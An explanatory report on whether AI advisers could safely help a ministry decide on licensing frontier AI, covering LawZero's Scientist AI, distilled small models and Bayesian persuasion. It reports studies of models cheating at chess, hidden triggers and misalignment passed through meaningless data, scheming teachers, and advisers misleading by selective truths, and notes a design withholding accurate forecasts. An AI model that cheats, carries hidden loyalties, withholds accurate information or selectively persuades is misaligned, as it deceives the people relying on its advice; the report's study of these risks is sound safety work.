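LawZero would first rewrite the training data through a process called contextualization, which turns "X" into "source S claimed X" and adds the date and place. Suppose the developer's chief executive has told a newspaper that licensing would force the company to leave the country. An ordinary language model learns to produce statements like the chief executive's. The rewritten data would instead record that the chief executive made the threat, which is true whatever the company really plans. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven results would still be written as plain facts.

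Contextualization is meant to stop the Predictor from learning to imitate people. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that training on text about undesirable behaviour makes models more likely to behave that way. When the Predictor reads a deceptive or self-serving text, its task is to explain why somebody wrote it.

The method also changes how much a repeated claim counts. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the company would really want to leave. A sincere company would make the threat 80% of the time, and a bluffing company would make it 60% of the time, because threats are easy to make. Hearing the threat raises the probability that it is sincere from 20% to 25%. If ten newspapers print the threat and a system counts each article as separate evidence, it will put the probability at 82%. The contextualized records show that all ten articles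 quote the same interview, so a good Predictor should stay at 25%. Contextualization only supplies the sources, though, and the Predictor still has to learn that articles with a common origin count for little more than one article.

#### Proposing hidden explanations

The Explainer then suggests unobserved statements that could explain the evidence. If the evidence includes somebody's claim, one of these statements must be that the claim is true. Here they might include "the threat is sincere", "the threat is a bargaining tactic" and "the company can buy enough electricity abroad". The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements and combines them. If the threat has a 25% chance of being sincere, and a sincere company leaves 90% of the time and a bluffing one 10% of the time, the probability that the developer leaves is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. Counting the ten articles separately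 would have given about 0.75.

Fornasiere and colleagues say the Explainer can produce misleading arguments as long as the Predictor judges them neutrally. This protects the ministry better against false suggestions than against missing ones. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a foreign government has secretly offered the company free electricity, which the company would certainly accept. If the probability without an offer is 0.3, the correct overall probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. If the Explainer never raises the possibility of an offer, and the Predictor's own first estimate does not allow for it, the ministry would be told 0.3. This could happen even though the Predictor's estimates were correct for the cases it considered.

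#### Allowing for the effect of the answer

In the licensing example, announcing a probability p changes the true probability to 0.2 + 0.6p. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested that the system could make predictions for an imagined world in which it did not exist or had no influence. The ministry would then get 0.3, the probability in a world where nobody hears the forecast.

The current design instead has the Predictor estimate what would happen if the scaffold released a particular answer. If the scaffold released 0.9, for example, the probability would be 0.74. Each such question has a single correct answer, so the Predictor has nothing to choose. The scaffold then looks for a self-consistent answer, which here is 0.5.

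The Predictor has to treat the release as an intervention, as if somebody had set the answer to 0.9. If it treated the release as evidence, it would infer from the 0.9 that the system had strong signs of a departure and raise its estimate, so a high answer could justify itself. Under an intervention, the released number changes predictions about later events but not beliefs about the past. Heitzig points out that the difference matters only if the Predictor models the process that produces its own reports.

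When several answers would prove correct, as for the startup founder, the scaffold has to choose among them using written criteria that others can audit. For example, it might pick the answer with the lowest predicted chance of harm. These predicted chances are also uncertain, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe evaluating such hypothetical releases accurately as an open problem.

#### Answering or withholding

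Before releasing the number, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the chance of a harmful event the designers have defined, both with and without releasing it. If releasing the number would raise that chance too much, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a recipe would yield a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the recipe a 55% chance of working and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

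This is sensible for toxins but awkward for policy. Suppose the designers' list of harmful events includes a serious AI incident, which has a probability of 17.5% with the licensing rule and 35% without it. Without a forecast, the ministry is equally likely to adopt or reject the rule, so the overall risk is about 26%. If the ministry is told that the developer has a 50% chance of leaving, its probability of adopting the rule falls to 20%. The overall risk then rises to 31.5%, which is a 29% increase in the odds of an incident. If the designers limit such increases to 10%, the scaffold will withhold the forecast, even though it is accurate, because it makes the ministry more likely to choose the riskier policy.

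That would be manipulation by selected true statements, though it would at least follow a written rule that the ministry could read. Bengio and colleagues assume in their analysis that silence is the cautious option, and they say that other situations need separate treatment. The licensing decision is one of those situations, because the minister has to decide even if the system doesn't answer.

The ministry may also need special permission to ask whether a company will move abroad. Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that a public version would be safe if users could ask only for facts and could not ask about the behaviour of agents. The second limit is meant to stop questions such as what an expert chemist would do to make a drug, but read literally, it also rules out the ministry's question.

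### What the training forbids

Consequence-invariant training means that no update to the model, and no choice between versions of it, depends on what happens after the model's answers are released. It rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results, keeping whichever version proved most accurate in live use, and scoring versions by the expected effects of their answers. The Predictor may still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers. Developers may also record what happened after a release and add it to the data for a later training run.

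A score-maximising oracle would announce that the developer is certain to leave or certain to stay. Under consequence-invariant training, the Predictor gains nothing by doing this, because its training data is fixed before it answers anyone.

The rule prevents developers from improving a forecaster in the most convenient way, by entering it in a live tournament, keeping the best version and recalibrating it on the results. They lose little accuracy if they can test on past events instead, although such tests suffer from leakage. The rule is harder to enforce outside the laboratory. A ministry that switched to whichever adviser had the best live record would be selecting Predictors by what happened after their answers. A developer that abandoned designs whose answers had caused embarrassment would be doing the same, even if no single training run broke the rule.

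The formal paper also gives a mathematical version of the requirement and illustrates it with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals whatever probability the Predictor announces between 1/4 and 3/4, so any forecast in that range is accurate. A Predictor could steer the marker to +10 using only accurate forecasts, by announcing 3/4 whenever the marker was below 10 and 1/4 whenever it was above.

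The mathematical requirement prevents this by using the symmetry between left and right. Nothing in the data distinguishes the two directions, so swapping them must leave the Predictor's answers equally valid. If it announces 3/4 at +5, it must announce 1/4 at −5, which pushes the marker away from +10. But the requirement allows the Predictor to keep driving the marker back to 0, because that behaviour stays the same when left and right are swapped. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this exception.

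Policy questions seldom have such symmetries. "The developer leaves" and "the developer stays" are not symmetric, since the existing evidence makes one more likely than the other. The formal paper acknowledges that the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist, and does not analyse how far it extends. It also says the requirement is hard to check by testing a finished system's answers. The ministry therefore has to get most of its reassurance from inspecting how the developer trained the Predictor.

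### A limit on the chance of a dangerous Predictor

Without a reward for steering, training could still produce a Predictor that steers by accident, so Bengio and colleagues try to limit the probability of this. The designers name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, with the scaffold's harm check on, would raise the probability of that event by more than a set amount compared with never answering.

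The argument compares Predictors that are about equally accurate. Training has a loss, a number that measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the Bayesian posterior, and a loss band is the group of Predictors whose losses are nearly equal. At every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band among networks with random settings, before any training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase a band's dangerous share. After training, the dangerous share of every band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability of a dangerous Predictor is an average across the bands, so it cannot exceed that bound.

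The hard part is showing that R_shell and C_bad are small. For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm takes many wrong answers that all err in the same direction. In their example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies and would have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of equally accurate Predictors would make each mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this calculation as an illustration, and their proof does not assume independence. For C_bad, they argue that training receives no signal about consequences, so it does not directly favour dangerous Predictors over harmless ones.

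Some invented numbers show how much depends on these two arguments.

| Situation | R_shell | C_bad | Upper limit on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm takes ten independent mistakes, each made by 1% of Predictors | 10⁻²⁰ | 1,000 | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| The same, but training strongly favours those mistakes | 10⁻²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 1, which says nothing |
| One blind spot, found in 0.1% of Predictors, causes all ten mistakes | 0.001 | 10 | 1% |
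| Harm takes a single mistake, made by 1% of Predictors | 0.01 | 10 | 10% |

A strategic adviser is closer to the last two rows than to the first. A ministry asks it a few very important questions, and a single wrong answer about licensing could do lasting damage. Its mistakes may also share a cause. A Predictor that gave too much weight to companies' statements about safety, for instance, would understate the danger in every answer about AI. Training could favour that bias without any signal about consequences, because companies publish more than their critics do.

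The formal paper also gives a geometric argument for the claim about R_shell. In the simplest case, equally inaccurate Predictors form the surface of a sphere with one dimension for each independent way of being wrong, and harm depends on only a few of those dimensions. If 100 of a million dimensions are relevant to harm, on average 0.01% of a Predictor's squared error lies in the harm-relevant dimensions. If a Predictor becomes dangerous at twice that share, the formula implies that at most about four in a billion Predictors are dangerous. If it becomes dangerous at 1.2 times the average share, the limit rises to 39%. The argument is therefore much weaker when a slightly above-average share is enough to cause harm. According to the paper, it could also fail if the training loss hardly penalises harmful errors.

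Nobody can calculate R_shell or C_bad for a real system. The 2025 paper proposes searching for dangerous Predictors within a narrow loss band, which could show that a claimed value is too low but could not confirm that it is correct. R_shell is especially hard to test because it includes networks that happen to be accurate without any training, and these are far too rare to find. People's intuitions about them also differ. In an online discussion of the paper, one participant gave "sample random networks until one scores well" as an example of a method few people would consider safer than ordinary training.

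### What the argument leaves out

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's press release for the formal paper, describes the result as a case that rests on assumptions and does not give an absolute guarantee. The case covers only the risk that the Predictor itself develops hidden goals. It does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or agents built on top of the Predictor, which LawZero is already researching.

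The Predictor is likely to make honest mistakes in the ministry's case. The claims about its accuracy apply as data and computing power grow without limit, and they assume that the mechanisms behind future events have already been at work in past ones. Few governments have licensed anything like frontier AI, so the Predictor would have to extrapolate from licensing in industries such as medicines or nuclear power, and the comparison might be poor. A well-trained Predictor should therefore give less extreme probabilities, which would be honest but would give the ministry less to act on.

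Somebody could also manipulate the starting weights or the dataset. In the example, the Predictor began with a 20% chance that the company would really want to leave. If an interested party removed the records of earlier relocations and the starting figure fell to 5%, the same calculation would give a 15% chance of departure instead of 30%. The Predictor would be reporting its evidence faithfully, and no test for hidden goals would find anything. The formal paper assumes neutral data and neutral starting weights and leaves attacks on them for other work. An adviser on AI policy is an obvious target because the companies that would need licences produce much of the relevant data.

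Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report everything it has detected internally. Scientist AI's designers say they solve this problem only in part. A network might detect from job advertisements and electricity contracts that a company is preparing to leave, yet still give 0.3 as its answer. Scientist AI addresses this by making the Explainer express hidden causes in ordinary language and by penalising explanations that do not support their conclusions, but knowledge that the network cannot put into words stays hidden. Bengio and colleagues reply that a network would still need a coordinated pattern of wrong answers to do harm with such knowledge, so their argument then depends on R_shell and C_bad.

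Even a perfect Predictor might not make the whole system safe. Each released answer might raise the odds of harm by slightly less than the limit, and a hundred such answers could add up to a large increase. The paper assumes that the total stays acceptable and says designers would have to check this for each use. It also leaves open what happens when several Predictors interact, as they would if a hundred banks and ministries each used one.

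*AI Safety* (2026) combines the Predictor with independent verification and controls on how the whole system operates. A ministry could check the Predictor's answers against a forecaster from another developer, or against human analysts who examine the same evidence without seeing those answers. Such checks would be particularly useful against slanted data and honest mistakes, which the formal argument does not cover.

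### Objections to the design

Other critics doubt that anyone can draw a firm line between predictors and agents. One commenter on the 2025 paper challenged the designers' contrast between a goal-directed chess engine and a classifier without goals. The commenter pointed out that a developer could train a classifier to grade chess moves by quality, and that it would become a chess player as soon as somebody labelled its outputs as moves. The ministry could likewise turn a predictor into an agent by asking it for the consequences of ten policies and always adopting the one with the best score.

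Another participant, who was not speaking for Bengio, replied that agency is a matter of degree. They said a system is more likely to become a dangerous agent the more its training rewards outcomes, the longer the period over which those outcomes are measured, and the more closely it interacts with the world. A system trained on a company's share price over many years would be at one extreme, and Scientist AI would be near the other. The first commenter agreed that the design helps but doubted that it offers any assurance at superhuman ability. A third pointed out that a less agentic method might need much more computing power to reach the same ability, and that the extra computing power might bring back some of the agency. Nobody in the discussion knew how to estimate the net effect.

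The commenter who raised the chess example also doubted that such a system could lack situational awareness (knowledge of its own place in the world), because a sufficiently capable generator of hypotheses would probably form some about itself. The 2025 paper claimed that Scientist AI would have no situational awareness, but in the 2026 design the Predictor models the effects of its own released answers, so the commenter seems to have been right on this point. The newer safety argument depends only on the absence of any training signal that would reward the system for using what it knows, and no longer on its ignorance of itself.

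The same commenter argued that a system could still have some freedom in how it fills in unknown details. Several world models may fit all the data, each giving a complete and consistent set of answers, and a very capable system could choose among them without anyone being able to tell. The design addresses this by having the Predictor average over the models according to their weights. This answer is convincing for the ideal posterior but weaker for a real network, which samples a small number of explanations and can omit some, as with the secret offer of electricity.

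Another critic, writing on LessWrong, raised two problems. One is that someone who asks how to cure cancer may get a list of steps that includes building an agent to do it. The scaffold's harm check is supposed to catch such answers, but it depends on the Predictor's estimate of the danger. The other is that a system cannot learn what causes what without acting in the world, because the same correlations fit many causal explanations. A reader replied that some assumptions help a lot, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The critic answered that a system relying on people's causal claims would only index existing knowledge.

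The criticism is too strong for subjects such as medicine, where the Predictor's data would include experiments. It applies much better to AI licensing, where nobody has run the experiment and the few precedents differ in many ways at once. The Predictor could answer the interventional question the ministry needs to ask, but its answer would depend heavily on causal assumptions taken from people who disagree about them.

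### What exists so far

In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues said they were testing each component at increasing scale. No results from these tests have turned up. The 2025 paper reported that earlier work, some of it co-written by Bengio, had used related methods to learn causal theories, but only within narrow subjects and with theories short enough for a network much smaller than today's leading models. The formal paper contains no experiments.

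The paper proposes several tests. Researchers could check whether the Predictor gives the same probability to a claim and its paraphrase, and whether it distinguishes "the company will leave" from "the chief executive said that the company will leave". They could create small artificial situations in which forecasts influence outcomes and see whether the Predictor learns to treat its own answers as interventions. They could also retrain an existing language model with contextualized data and compare it with the original.

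A ministry is likely to be offered something like this last experiment first. From the start, Bengio and colleagues planned a short-term version, made by fine-tuning an existing model to estimate risks, and a long-term version trained from scratch. They expected only the long-term version to avoid the habits that models acquire by imitating people and pursuing rewards. The formal paper's argument also assumes that the Predictor does not start from an existing language model, so the bound would not apply to the short-term version, though that version could still give useful warnings.

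## Can a small distilled model do the analysis?

Scientist AI would keep a system's intelligence but remove its goals. A developer could instead use ordinary training methods and give the ministry a much weaker model, trained on a stronger model's outputs to do a few kinds of analysis. Developers already make small models this way, so this design has been tested in experiments as well as debated.

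### How a large model trains a small one

Developers call the large model the teacher and the small one the student. Suppose the ministry wants help predicting how companies will respond to new rules. The developer could collect 20,000 past cases in which a regulator introduced a rule and have the teacher write an analysis of each. The developer would then discard the poor analyses, train the student to reproduce the rest, and test it on cases kept out of the training set.

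The student can learn from the teacher's finished text or from its probabilities. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. To teach the probabilities, the developer trains the student to reduce the loss

L = Σ p_T(v) × ln(p_T(v) / p_S(v)),

where the sum covers every possible token v, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for it. The developer averages this over all positions in the text. The loss is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the teacher gives 70% to "stay" and 30% to "leave" while the student gives each 50%, the loss is 0.082. A student that learned from text alone would see only the word the teacher happened to write, and it would need many similar cases to learn that the teacher was 70% sure.

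*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also uses on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies its probabilities. The paper swaps p_S and p_T in the formula, so the student's loss is highest when it favours words the teacher would almost never write.

Either loss rewards agreement with the teacher, whether or not the teacher is right. If the teacher understates the danger in every case about AI, a student that copies it perfectly has a loss of zero. That student would also get full marks on a held-out test that uses the teacher's answers as the key. The ministry should therefore ask for held-out cases marked against what the companies actually did.

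### Is a weaker model easier to trust?

The main argument for a small student model is that it would be too weak to carry out a long deception. An adviser with a hidden goal would have to predict how the minister will react, recognise tests, and keep its story consistent over many answers. If each answer has a 95% chance of being consistent, the chance of fifty consistent answers in a row is about 8%. At 99.9% per answer, it is about 95%. *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a similar assumption, that models that have only learned to predict text are unlikely to be coherently misaligned as long as they are not much more powerful than today's. We found no experiment that tests the argument on an adviser.

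Some results count against a simple version of this idea. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, a chess game that it could win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the board. It tried to cheat in 10.9% of games before the researchers had trained it.

Small models can also give harmful advice without any plan to do so. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on harmful answers in one field, such as medicine. The models then gave harmful answers about finance and sport. This happened more often on open-ended questions, which leave more room for a plausible but harmful answer than a request to summarise a passage of mathematics. Most of a ministry's strategic questions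 are open-ended.

The argument also applies only to long deceptions, but a ministry may act on a single answer. And a student model doesn't need to be able to devise a misleading analysis if its teacher has already written thousands for it to copy.

Small distilled models are also easier to inspect. A ministry that holds a model's weights can run it on its own computers, which keeps the questions private and stops the developer from changing the model unannounced. This is cheap with a small model, and researchers can experiment on it without a large budget. A determined team could also read all 20,000 analyses used to train the student. But the student's starting model had already learned from a vast amount of other text, so the team would be reading only the data from the last stage of training. In tests, reading that data didn't always reveal what a student would learn.

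### What students learn from meaningless numbers

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a teacher model can pass a trait to a student through unrelated data, an effect they call subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open models. They told a teacher that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They removed every reply that contained anything else, so anyone inspecting the training data would have seen only numbers. They then trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining sequences and asked about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each. When the animal was the wolf, the share of answers naming it rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

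Cloud's group also found that students became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher. They found the effect only when teacher and student started from the same base model (the network before fine-tuning). For example, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, in roughly the same direction whatever the question. The shift slightly changes which digits the teacher writes. A student with the same starting weights learns to match those digits by acquiring a similar shift, which also gives it the love of the animal. Another model represents concepts differently, so the same digits do not push it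 towards the same trait. When Blank and colleagues undid the shift in a trained student, more than half of the acquired behaviour disappeared.

#### Does the effect reach a smaller student?

A small student cannot start from the same weights as a larger teacher, so a small distilled adviser would be safe from this effect if it required a shared base. Tang and colleagues found that it does not. They counted how often a student preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than every control student did, where the controls had learned from a teacher without that preference. This happened in 97% of runs when student and teacher started from the same model, 18% when they differed in size, and 14% when they had different designs. The last two figures are still well above chance. Among the students that exceeded every control, the typical gain in preference fell from 35 percentage points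 with a shared model to about 2 with models of different sizes or designs.

Learning from probabilities made the transfer more consistent. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. However, the smallest model in one family acquired little from any of the larger models in that family, and a small adviser would also be learning from a larger model. These results all concern harmless preferences in models that are mostly tiny by current standards. Tang and colleagues also cite two groups that passed preferences between model families through ordinary text, after filtering out any mention of the preference. Those results are closer to the ministry's case than the number sequences are, because an adviser would learn from ordinary text.

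Other results suggest that the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues got it only when they used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small add-on. It vanished when they retrained the whole network. It also mostly vanished when they changed the standard instruction before every training example, with the student naming wolves in 12.9% of its answers instead of 50.4%. But Tang and colleagues produced the effect by retraining a whole network, though a much smaller one, so a developer cannot rely on full retraining to prevent it.

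#### Skills, triggers and cheating

Preferences for animals are simpler than the traits that would worry a ministry, so Dubiński and colleagues gave teacher models more complicated traits and trained students from the same base model on unrelated text.

| Teacher's trait | Training text | Teacher | Student | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating at chess | Number sequences | Nearly all games | 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |
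| Answering in French if the question contains a woman's name | Number sequences | 95.5% of such questions | 23.5% | 0% with men's names |
| Counting letters correctly | Answers to unrelated instructions | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |

The French trait resembles a hidden loyalty because the student behaves normally unless a question contains the trigger. A test without any women's names would not have revealed the trait. Similarly, an adviser that slanted its answers only when a question named a particular company would pass a test that never named that company.

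Dubiński and colleagues present these results as proof that such traits can transfer, but they don't estimate how often this would happen in commercial training. Some of the transfers depended on unusual settings, such as training only certain parts of the network. When they trained a model with a different base on the letter-counting teacher's answers, it did not pick up the skill, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for a control.

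A student can become misaligned even when it writes its own training text. Askin and colleagues had a misaligned teacher only score the words chosen by a student from the same base model. The student still became misaligned, and more strongly than students that learned from the teacher's text. They conclude that the teacher determines the subjects and tasks in which the misalignment is strongest, while the training data determine how much of it the student acquires. Retraining on good examples from almost any one field and task made the harmful answers rare again. This is encouraging for careless advice, but it doesn't show that deliberate deception would disappear as easily.

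*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to use the changes in a student's weights to identify a trait it has acquired, without the training data. This supports the claim that people can study small models, but only for simple traits that researchers planted. Finding a bias that nobody planted would be harder, partly because the student may not show the teacher's exact trait. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher that favours one colour also makes students favour similar colours.

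### Can a bad teacher produce a good student?

Redwood Research considers a developer who suspects that a powerful teacher model is seriously misaligned, for example because it earned rewards by cheating throughout training. The developer couldn't simply remove the cheating episodes during training, because the teacher was also learning useful skills from them. After training, however, the teacher can produce examples on any task, so the developer can choose tasks on which it doesn't cheat and filter out any remaining cheating. A student model trained on these clean examples might learn the skills without becoming misaligned.

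Filtering the teacher's outputs could fail to keep its misalignment out of the student if the bad examples are too subtle to catch, especially if the teacher sabotages them deliberately. Even with no bad examples, the exact pattern of the outputs may carry so much information about the teacher that the student develops a similar internal structure. Subliminal learning shows this happening on a small scale. Distillation may also repeat whatever caused the misalignment in the first place. Perhaps any sufficiently capable system tends to become a schemer, one that behaves well only until it can safely pursue its own goals. Redwood Research thinks that case may be hopeless.

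Redwood Research's analysis mostly assumes a student about as large as the teacher that recovers the teacher's full abilities. A ministry's student would stay weak, so it may avoid misalignment that appears only in very capable systems. Its weakness would not stop it from copying subtle sabotage, though, and could make the sabotage harder to find. Redwood suggests questioning the student during training, once it has learned enough to understand a sabotaged example but before it is misaligned enough to lie about it. The developer could make that point easier to find by saving the suspicious examples until last. A small student might never reach it, because it could learn to repeat a misleading analysis without understanding what is wrong with it.

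Distillation takes much less compute than training the teacher with reinforcement learning, so the developer can repeat it many times, leaving out a different part of the data each time to see which part causes a behaviour. Redwood Research rates these techniques as mildly to moderately promising and says their effectiveness is hard to judge in advance.

### Small models that forecast

A small model can also learn from events instead of from a teacher's opinions, which avoids much of the inheritance problem. Chandak, Goel and colleagues built OpenForecaster8B this way from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model (*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, 2025). They had language models turn about 248,000 news articles into some 745,000 short-answer questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister on a given date. Over 40% of the questions that passed the first checks contained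 the answer, and training on unfiltered questions made the model worse. Strict filtering left about 52,000 questions.

The model gives an answer and a probability q that it is right. The reward is a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. A correct answer gets 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one gets −q². With this reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.01 at q = 0.1, barely more than the zero it gets at q = 0. Adding one point for every correct answer raises the guess's expected reward to 0.11. With this change, the model answered "Unknown" about 4% of the time.

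Chandak and colleagues tested the model on 302 questions about events between May and August 2025. It scored better than GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 15 times as many parameters, on the combined measure of accuracy and calibration. It was also right more often than Qwen3-235B, though slightly less often than some other large models. On an outside set of 86 questions, it was right more often than every model they compared it with, but a few larger models beat it on questions from Metaculus. Its forecasts about events up to 2028 became more consistent with each other, by 44% on one measure and 19% on another.

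This is good evidence that training can make up for a large difference in size on short factual forecasts. However, the rivals were not the strongest models of their day, so the result does not show that a small model can equal the systems that now match superforecasters. Much of the accuracy also came from information supplied to the models. Giving each one five short news extracts, none from the last month before the answer became known, raised accuracy by 9 to 18%. Few such extracts would exist for a question about a licensing rule that no country has tried.

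### Small models that advise larger ones

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, tested small models as advisers to another AI rather than to people. A small Qwen model reads a task and writes advice, which is added to a larger model's instructions. They trained only the adviser, using reinforcement learning that rewards it according to how well the larger model then does.

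GPT-4.1 mini calculated people's taxes correctly 64.8% of the time alone and 76.8% of the time with a trained adviser. The same adviser raised the accuracy of the much stronger GPT-5.2 from 67.2% to 85.6%, although the test set had only 25 examples. On coding tasks, another adviser cut Gemini 3 Pro's average number of steps from 31.7 to 26.3 without reducing the share of problems it solved.

Before training, the tax adviser gave bad advice that lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy to 52.0%. Good advice helped only when the adviser had learned something that the larger model lacked. An adviser raised GPT-4o mini's score for translating from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, from 33.1 to 45.8 on a scale of similarity to the correct text. It raised GPT-5's score only from 46.2 to 47.8, because GPT-5 already translated well. Advisers produced no significant gain on ordinary mathematics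 problems. A ministry might similarly get useful advice from a small model that had learned the details of its licensing law, but little from one that repeats general knowledge about regulation.

The reward used to train these advisers is troubling for a ministry, because they learned whatever wording got the desired result from the advised model. In one experiment, each user had an undisclosed preference for reviews of a certain length, and the adviser learned to get reviews of that length out of GPT-4o mini, earning 0.94 of a possible 1. GPT-4o mini scored lower when it was told every user's preference directly. A system that optimised its advice to a minister in this way would learn how to influence her, which consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent.

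The method would also be impractical. Asawa and colleagues estimate that training on 200 examples takes about 32,000 calls to the advised model. No minister makes 32,000 decisions with results that can be scored, so a developer would probably train the adviser on simulated ministers, and it would learn what persuades them.

### Why strategy suffers more than narrow tasks

The tax test gave the model everything it needed: the complete filing instructions and each person's details. A strategic question doesn't come with a list of the relevant facts. To judge a licensing rule, an analyst might need to know about chip exports, company finances, a failed rule in another industry and the politics of a neighbouring country. Suppose a small model has kept 90% of the relevant knowledge, with the gaps scattered at random. It will have every fact it needs for 81% of tasks that depend on two facts, but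 for only 12% of questions that depend on twenty. A missing fact may be decisive, and the analysis will look complete without it.

Document search can supply facts that a model looks for, but a model that has never learned how export controls affect training runs has no reason to look up those controls.

Narrow training also makes skills brittle. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 examples to predict the output of a small random network from four numbers. The model explained 92% of the variation in the output on new numbers, but only 49% when they wrote the numbers out as English words. A new kind of rule differs from the rules regulators introduced in the past at least as much as words differ from digits. A student could therefore do well on held-out cases from the developer's collection and badly on the ministry's question.

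The developer can add more subjects to the training data, and Redwood Research expects pressure to do so because nobody can predict which knowledge the model will need. Each addition leaves more text to inspect and makes the model more capable, which weakens the reasons for trusting it. The choice is especially difficult for AI policy, because knowledge of AI is what an adviser on licensing frontier AI needs most. Redwood Research suggests that distillation could produce a capable model with very little explicit knowledge of AI, which would make it harder for the model to work out how its developers test and control it.

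## How can an adviser that only answers questions still mislead?

A small model that knows little about AI still selects what to tell the minister from what it does know. An adviser can make her more likely to pick the option it favours by choosing which true statements to tell her, even if she reasons perfectly and knows which option it favours. Economists have worked out the limits of this influence.

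### Persuading a listener who makes no mistakes

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. The judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty and will convict if that estimate reaches 50%. The prosecutor must by law report everything his investigation finds, but he decides which witnesses to call and which tests to run.

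A ministry that consults an adviser about one proposal after another is in a similar position. Suppose 30 out of 100 proposals are good, and the ministry adopts any proposal with at least a 50% chance of being good. Without advice it adopts none, and with complete information it adopts the 30 good ones. An adviser that wants as many adoptions as possible reports favourably on all 30 good proposals and on 30 of the 70 bad ones. A proposal with a favourable report then has a 50% chance of being good, so the ministry adopts all 60. Even if it knows the adviser's rule exactly, it has no reason to ignore a favourable report.

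The ministry gains nothing from this advice. If it had rejected every proposal, it would have been right about the 70 bad ones. With the adviser, it is right about the 30 good proposals it adopts and the 40 bad ones it rejects, also 70 in total.

The adviser benefits because the ministry acts on a threshold. A stricter threshold helps even if the ministry privately thinks 50% is good enough. If the ministry announced that it would adopt only proposals rated at least 75% and kept to this, the adviser could get only 10 bad proposals adopted, and the ministry would be right about 90 of the 100. But it would also reject some proposals that an honest but uncertain adviser had correctly rated at 60%.

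A forecaster can mislead in the same way. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study an expert whose listener trusts forecasts as long as they pass a calibration test. In their example, there is an 80% chance that each day's weather will be the same as the day before, so an honest forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster who blends these cases into vaguer forecasts of 60% and 40% also passes the test, but one who exaggerates them to 100% and 0% fails. Jain and Perchet prove that, in the long run, an expert can pass by merging cases but not by exaggerating. If the penalty for failing is large enough, the expert's best result is the one in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model.

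In the ministry's case, a forecaster that knew which proposals were good could forecast 50% for the 60 it wanted adopted and 0% for the rest. Half of the 60 would turn out to be good and none of the rest would, so its calibration would be perfect. Its average Brier score would be 0.15, better than the 0.21 of a forecaster who always said 30%, so it would look useful. An honest forecaster with the same knowledge would score 0, but the ministry would notice the difference only if it had one to compare against.

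### How well the model fits an AI adviser

The model assumes that the ministry and the adviser start from the same 30% estimate, that the ministry knows how the adviser selects its reports, and that the adviser cannot change a report after seeing the evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to settings where the last assumption is realistic, such as drug trials that researchers must register in advance. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) adds that the outcome is the same if the adviser publicly chooses how much to learn and then decides which verifiable facts to reveal.

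An AI model with fixed weights comes fairly close to this. It applies the same policy to every user, so a ministry could estimate that policy by running the model on thousands of old proposals whose results are known. This stops working if the developer updates the model or the model recognises the test. The theoretical model also requires a list of all possible states of the world. A participant in *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong discussion of persuasive AI, expects such a list to be practically impossible to write in most cases, and a ministry deciding on AI licensing certainly could not write one.

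Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that an adviser who cannot commit to a policy never does better than one who can, so no adviser could achieve more than 60% here. This limit applies only if the listener understands how the adviser selects what to say.

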